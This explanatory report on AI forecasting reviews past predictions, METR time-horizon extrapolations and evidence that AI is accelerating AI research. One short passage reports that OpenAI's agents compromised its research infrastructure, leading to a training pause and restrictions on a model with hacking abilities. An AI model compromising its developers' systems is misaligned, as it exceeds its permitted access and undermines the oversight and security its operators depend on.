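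The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the average hides the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so their forecast began too high but grew at roughly the right rate. That is a fair defence of the growth rate, but it also means they misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research, which nobody can observe directly.

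Progress a little slower than *AI 2027* describes can also be consistent with what its authors expected. One of them commented on *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for speed, meaning a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower. However, the grades so far mostly cover the part of the scenario in which existing trends continue. The dramatic acceleration of AI research is set in 2027.

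### The forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. That soon looked too low, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. METR's November results suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours, which is near the top of Cotra's original range and well below the new estimate. Cotra may have overcorrected, though the year is not over and measurements of long tasks are rough.

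Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five fields, giving AI an 80% chance of doing one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. AI systems had earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But Cotra found no documented case of an agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and was sure that none had organised a wedding.

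In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

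Many of the comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, a group of experts it regularly asks for forecasts. Most of them expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and they passed that by July.

Todd made bolder forecasts than most of the panel but still underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

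Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. Todd had also read low scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect the benchmark to stay difficult for models much longer than it does.

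The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027. But Todd, like most forecasters, was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

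### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. By 2025 US regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology, yet hospitals were short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

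Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla did neither on time, and its first robotaxi service opened in 2025 with an employee in each car. Waymo, a competitor, was giving the public driverless rides in Phoenix by 2020. Driverless cars therefore worked in one place at about the time the optimists expected, but took far longer to spread.

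The dates given in more recent forecasts have also passed. In mid-2024 Musk expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, in less than two years, according to the business newsletter Every. By mid-2026, the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true inside Anthropic, but it was not true of programmers in general.

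Before 2021, even careful forecasters may have tended to expect faster AI progress than occurred. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of this bias. The site's forecasts were useful but not very accurate. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* gives its combined forecast a Brier score of 0.182 on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One who always gives the correct answer a probability of about 57% scores 0.182.

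### What separates the hits from the misses

Forecasts about radiology, self-driving cars, chip factories and AI propaganda fit a pattern in which forecasters underestimate benchmark results and overestimate effects in the world. Revenue is an exception, because forecasters have repeatedly set it too low even though it depends on customers finding AI worth paying for.

A better dividing line may be who decides the outcome. Revenue grows through millions of separate purchases, and its numerical record gives forecasters a trend to extend. A driverless taxi service needs a regulator's permission, and a national AI programme needs a government that wants one. Neither has such a trend, and a single refusal can delay either for years. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he overestimates everything physical. He points out that the 2021 scenario did not have robots everywhere or self-driving cars, and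 that chatbots spread faster than he predicted.

Forecasts also get less accurate the further ahead they reach, partly because errors in a growth rate compound. If someone expects revenue to triple each year and it grows 4.8-fold instead, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about 4 after three. In the grading of Kokotajlo's essay, the share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

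Forecasts of more distant dates have been unstable. AI researchers' median date for AGI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018, and by 2023 it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The researchers may have been responding to real progress, but forecasters have also long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, and in 2023, 2047 was 24 years away.

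Extending a trend has usually worked better than guessing from how hard a task seems. Researchers had no trend to extend when they predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054, and neither did Hinton when he reasoned that AI able to read scans would replace radiologists. The method needs a fairly long record, though. MATH was a new benchmark in 2021 and had only a few results, all low, so its past scores gave no sign of a jump to 50%. Steinhardt forecast well the following year by asking what would cause the next improvement, which suggests that knowing the causes helps most when the record is short.

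Forecasts that come true are more likely to become famous, so the record of famous forecasts looks better than it should. If 200 people had each published a five-year scenario in 2021 with a 2% chance of being mostly right, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them was mostly right in 2026. Kokotajlo's essay owes some of its fame to having come true. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his method because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions, and it has predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred.

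Another selection effect makes forecasters look too cautious. A forecast that AI will do something in 2054 can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI does it, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054. So a review written in 2026 will find many of the long-range forecasts that were too slow and few that were too fast. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this problem because the result can be above or below the forecast. In the tests from 2021 and 2022, AI still beat most of those forecasts for language and mathematics, so forecasters did underestimate progress there. The survey for 2025 had smaller errors, and its forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified.

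All of these contests also took place while developers were increasing training compute about fivefold a year, so none tested how well forecasters would recognise a slowdown or how quickly they would adjust to one.

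## What the trend implies for the next few years

In November 2026 the best AI models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. Reaching a working month (about 167 hours) would take about 2.1 doublings, and reaching a working year (about 2,000 hours) would take about 5.6.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate that Faisal reports, it will reach a month in about 7 months and a year in about 20 months. If it doubles every 7 months, METR's average since 2019, it will reach a month in about 14 months and a year in about 40 months.

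These dates are later if the required success rate is 80%. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index to estimate the horizons of an earlier model, Claude Mythos, at about 40 hours for 50% success and 6 hours for 80%. From 6 hours, the horizon would have to double 4.8 times to reach a working month and 8.4 times to reach a working year.

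| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One month, 80% success | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year, 80% success | May 2029 | October 2031 |

The 80% dates assume that both horizons double at the same rate. They did in METR's original data, but the 80% horizon barely grew in the figures for OpenAI's internal work, so these dates may be too early for ordinary jobs.

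An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon today is 20 hours or 80, every date moves by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or 7 months depending on the growth rate. Switching between the two growth rates moves the date for year-long tasks by 20 months. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* used the seven-month doubling time and an earlier starting point, and projected month-long tasks by 2030. Even at that rate, today's starting point gives early 2028.

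A year-long horizon would also be less useful than it sounds. It would apply to well-specified software tasks, with their length measured by how long they take people new to the job. An employer who handed over a dozen such projects could expect about six to fail, and would have to identify the failed ones.

### The shape of the curve

All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

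D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. With D = 3.6, making each doubling just 10% quicker or slower than the last gives these results:

| | 10% quicker each time | Steady | 10% slower each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to a one-month horizon | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Horizon after one year | 580 hours | 400 hours | 320 hours |
| Months to a one-year horizon | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Horizon after three years | No limit | 41,000 hours | 6,200 hours |

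The three curves reach the first milestone less than a month apart. A year from now, their horizons would be within a factor of two of one another, a smaller spread than the factor of twelve in the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. After three years, one curve gives a horizon of about three working years and another gives a horizon with no limit.

An unlimited horizon may be possible. A person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, because both need the same skills of planning, remembering and noticing mistakes. If AI agents learn those skills, later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports strong disagreement about how much to expect this, and about whether any finite horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

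The trend could be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a limit. That limit might be a shortage of compute, or of tasks that a computer can mark. Progress could also slow without flattening. If the faster pace since 2024 came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, the doubling time could return to seven months. If that happened at the start of 2028, the year-long horizon would arrive in February 2029 instead of July 2028.

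Epoch AI tested how well past data can distinguish between different curves. It fitted eight curves to several measures of progress, including the logarithm of METR's horizons, on which steady doubling is a straight line. The eight included a straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked its predictions against later ones, mainly those from the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

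The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. None of the eight was S-shaped, so the test gives no evidence against a coming slowdown.

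### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and the supply of chips about 2.5-fold. If compute growth slows to the growth rate of chip supply at the start of 2028, and the horizon's growth slows in the same proportion, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.3, because compute would double 1.3 times a year instead of 2.3. The year-long horizon would then arrive in January 2029, six months later than without the slowdown.

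If companies stopped increasing their spending in 2028, better chips alone would raise compute by about 50% a year. The horizon would then double about every 14 months and reach a year in April 2030. On the slower trend, where the horizon doubles every seven months before the freeze, the same freeze would delay the year-long horizon from 2030 to 2036.

These figures assume that better algorithms depend on compute as much as training does, which is the pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues' work. If only half of progress depended on compute, the slowdown to the rate of chip supply would cause a delay of about two months instead of six. A compute shortage would therefore have little effect on forecasts for 2027 but could greatly change those for 2030.

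### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence that this has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

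The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

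#### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, for reasons Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from growth in training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four units requires algorithms to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms already contribute two-thirds of progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

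Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Tripling that rate without extra compute takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. By this estimate, AI helps each researcher as much as thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast would.

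In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated gains of up to 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In April, Anthropic's staff survey had put the gain at four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up across all of the staff's work very unlikely. METR's later findings make large gains more plausible, but Cotra's estimate depends on the square-root rule. If experiments matter more than labour, the same doubling of progress would require an even larger speed-up, which would give reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

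#### How the loop could compound

If a lab now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, and each such step doubles the pace again, the next step takes three months and the one after that six weeks. The steps take no more than twelve months in total, however many there are. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year.

If each step raises the pace by 20%, three steps take about 15 months, compared with 10.5 if the pace doubles and 18 if it does not change. The outcome depends mainly on whether better AI adds speed faster than the remaining ideas get harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders cannot check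 that conclusion.

OpenAI has described some of these limits in its own research. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked, but very little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If agents did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only five times as fast.

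Safety problems can slow the loop too. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Computing time for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one model may therefore do little to reduce total research.

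#### Doubts about the trend lines

AECI covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic may have tuned its models to such benchmarks. METR warned that such tuning, or unusually slow progress in the earlier period, could have inflated its estimate. When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

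It is also unclear whether progress sped up or simply jumped. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores fitted quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The figure rose to 1.69 when dprkay assumed that researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from the new model.

A forecast should include a one-time jump only once but apply a lasting increase in the rate of progress to every year. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year but rose by 30 last year. If the rate has doubled, the score should rise by another 30 points next year. If 6 of the 30 points came from one unusually large model, the score should rise by 24.

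Mowshowitz replies that the scores of released models alone might fit a single jump, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Those models do rule out a jump with no change in slope, but they don't rule out dprkay's combination of a jump and a change in slope. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that pace. Each rise in the slope of the index means a shorter doubling time for the horizon, so even this reading gives faster-than-exponential growth.

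AI may also not be the only cause. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. dprkay adds that spending on AI tokens per researcher has been growing too fast for that growth to continue for long.

#### A randomized test

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from those of hiring and enthusiasm, but developers increasingly refuse to work without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with METR's second trial. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

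METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

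This gain comes from replacing one model with another released about four months later, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, for example, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. But making a program run faster is an ideal task for AI, because a computer can measure the result immediately. The pilot is evidence of rapid gains on one part of AI research, but it doesn't show how much those gains speed up the research as a whole.

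### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed regular forecasts. For most of 2026 its main milestone was an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecast dates forward by about a year and a half in April. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

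In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, a gain of 1 over the speed without AI. An automated coder would need about 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which at five months each puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the starting value. METR's second trial found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times for some developers, and starting from that figure would give spring 2030. Starting from the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey would give September 2027. After weighing all their methods, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

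Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Using METR's assessment, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

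| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

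Most of these methods agree on 2027, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on evidence from one company, and two of them can use its employees' estimates. The outside evidence is weakest on research judgment, since the newest models did no better than chance on the TASTE test of research proposals. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their change, so if METR's estimate is wrong, the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

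OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September carries out tasks that people define. OpenAI reports strong progress, but its target is not a neutral forecast. By March 2028, the best models would have a 50% horizon of about five working months on the 3.6-month trend, or a little over one month on the seven-month trend, though neither figure measures the ability to choose a good research question.

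Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and he has proposed testing whether one that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because Hassabis's test requires matching Einstein, which is far beyond most people.

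Larger groups of experts with a wider range of views have usually given later dates than the AI Futures Project, such as the 2047 median for AGI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But they have recently underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

AISI interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from doing most mental work. It chose mainly people who think larger language models will be enough, but they still named problems that a longer time horizon would not solve by itself, such as handling messy surroundings, learning on the job and producing original ideas. Some thought AGI would be impossible unless models could keep learning after release.

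### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed. A benchmark can show within weeks that a method has improved, but a hospital that wants to use the product must test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

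When factory owners first adopted electric power, they replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned buildings and production lines so that each machine could have its own motor, which took about forty years. A company that gives its employees an AI agent but keeps every meeting, form and approval may similarly gain little until it reorganizes its work.

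Narayanan and Kapoor, like Naam, distrust benchmarks as a guide to usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Newsroom America reports that, after METR's November results, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative tests and thought much more work was needed.

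Business behaviour gives this view some support. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* contrasted companies' caution with news that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. Companies have good reason to be careful while agents still fail unpredictably. A bank that automates loan decisions has to explain its refusals to customers and regulators, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not change who is responsible for a wrong decision.

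Narayanan and Kapoor's argument faces two good objections. First, AI has spread much faster than electricity did, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of its release. AI companies' revenue has also repeatedly grown faster than forecasters expected. Second, more capable AI could speed up its own adoption by converting old records, rewriting software and training staff. The argument is strongest where the delay comes from law, safety testing or trust, because more capable software cannot simply resolve these for a company.

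Slow adoption across the economy also does not prevent a feedback loop in AI research. That loop needs only a few companies to adopt AI, and those companies build, approve and use the tools themselves. Models could improve very quickly inside OpenAI and Anthropic while most offices and hospitals changed slowly.

Forecasters who disagree about both questions can therefore still agree about the next benchmark score. Suppose employers take 15 years to fully adopt an AI system that can do a certain job. If the system arrives in 2030 rather than 2028, adoption finishes in 2045 rather than 2043. An employment forecast would then depend much less on whether the doubling time is 3.6 or seven months than on how long employers take to adopt the system, which METR's chart does not measure.
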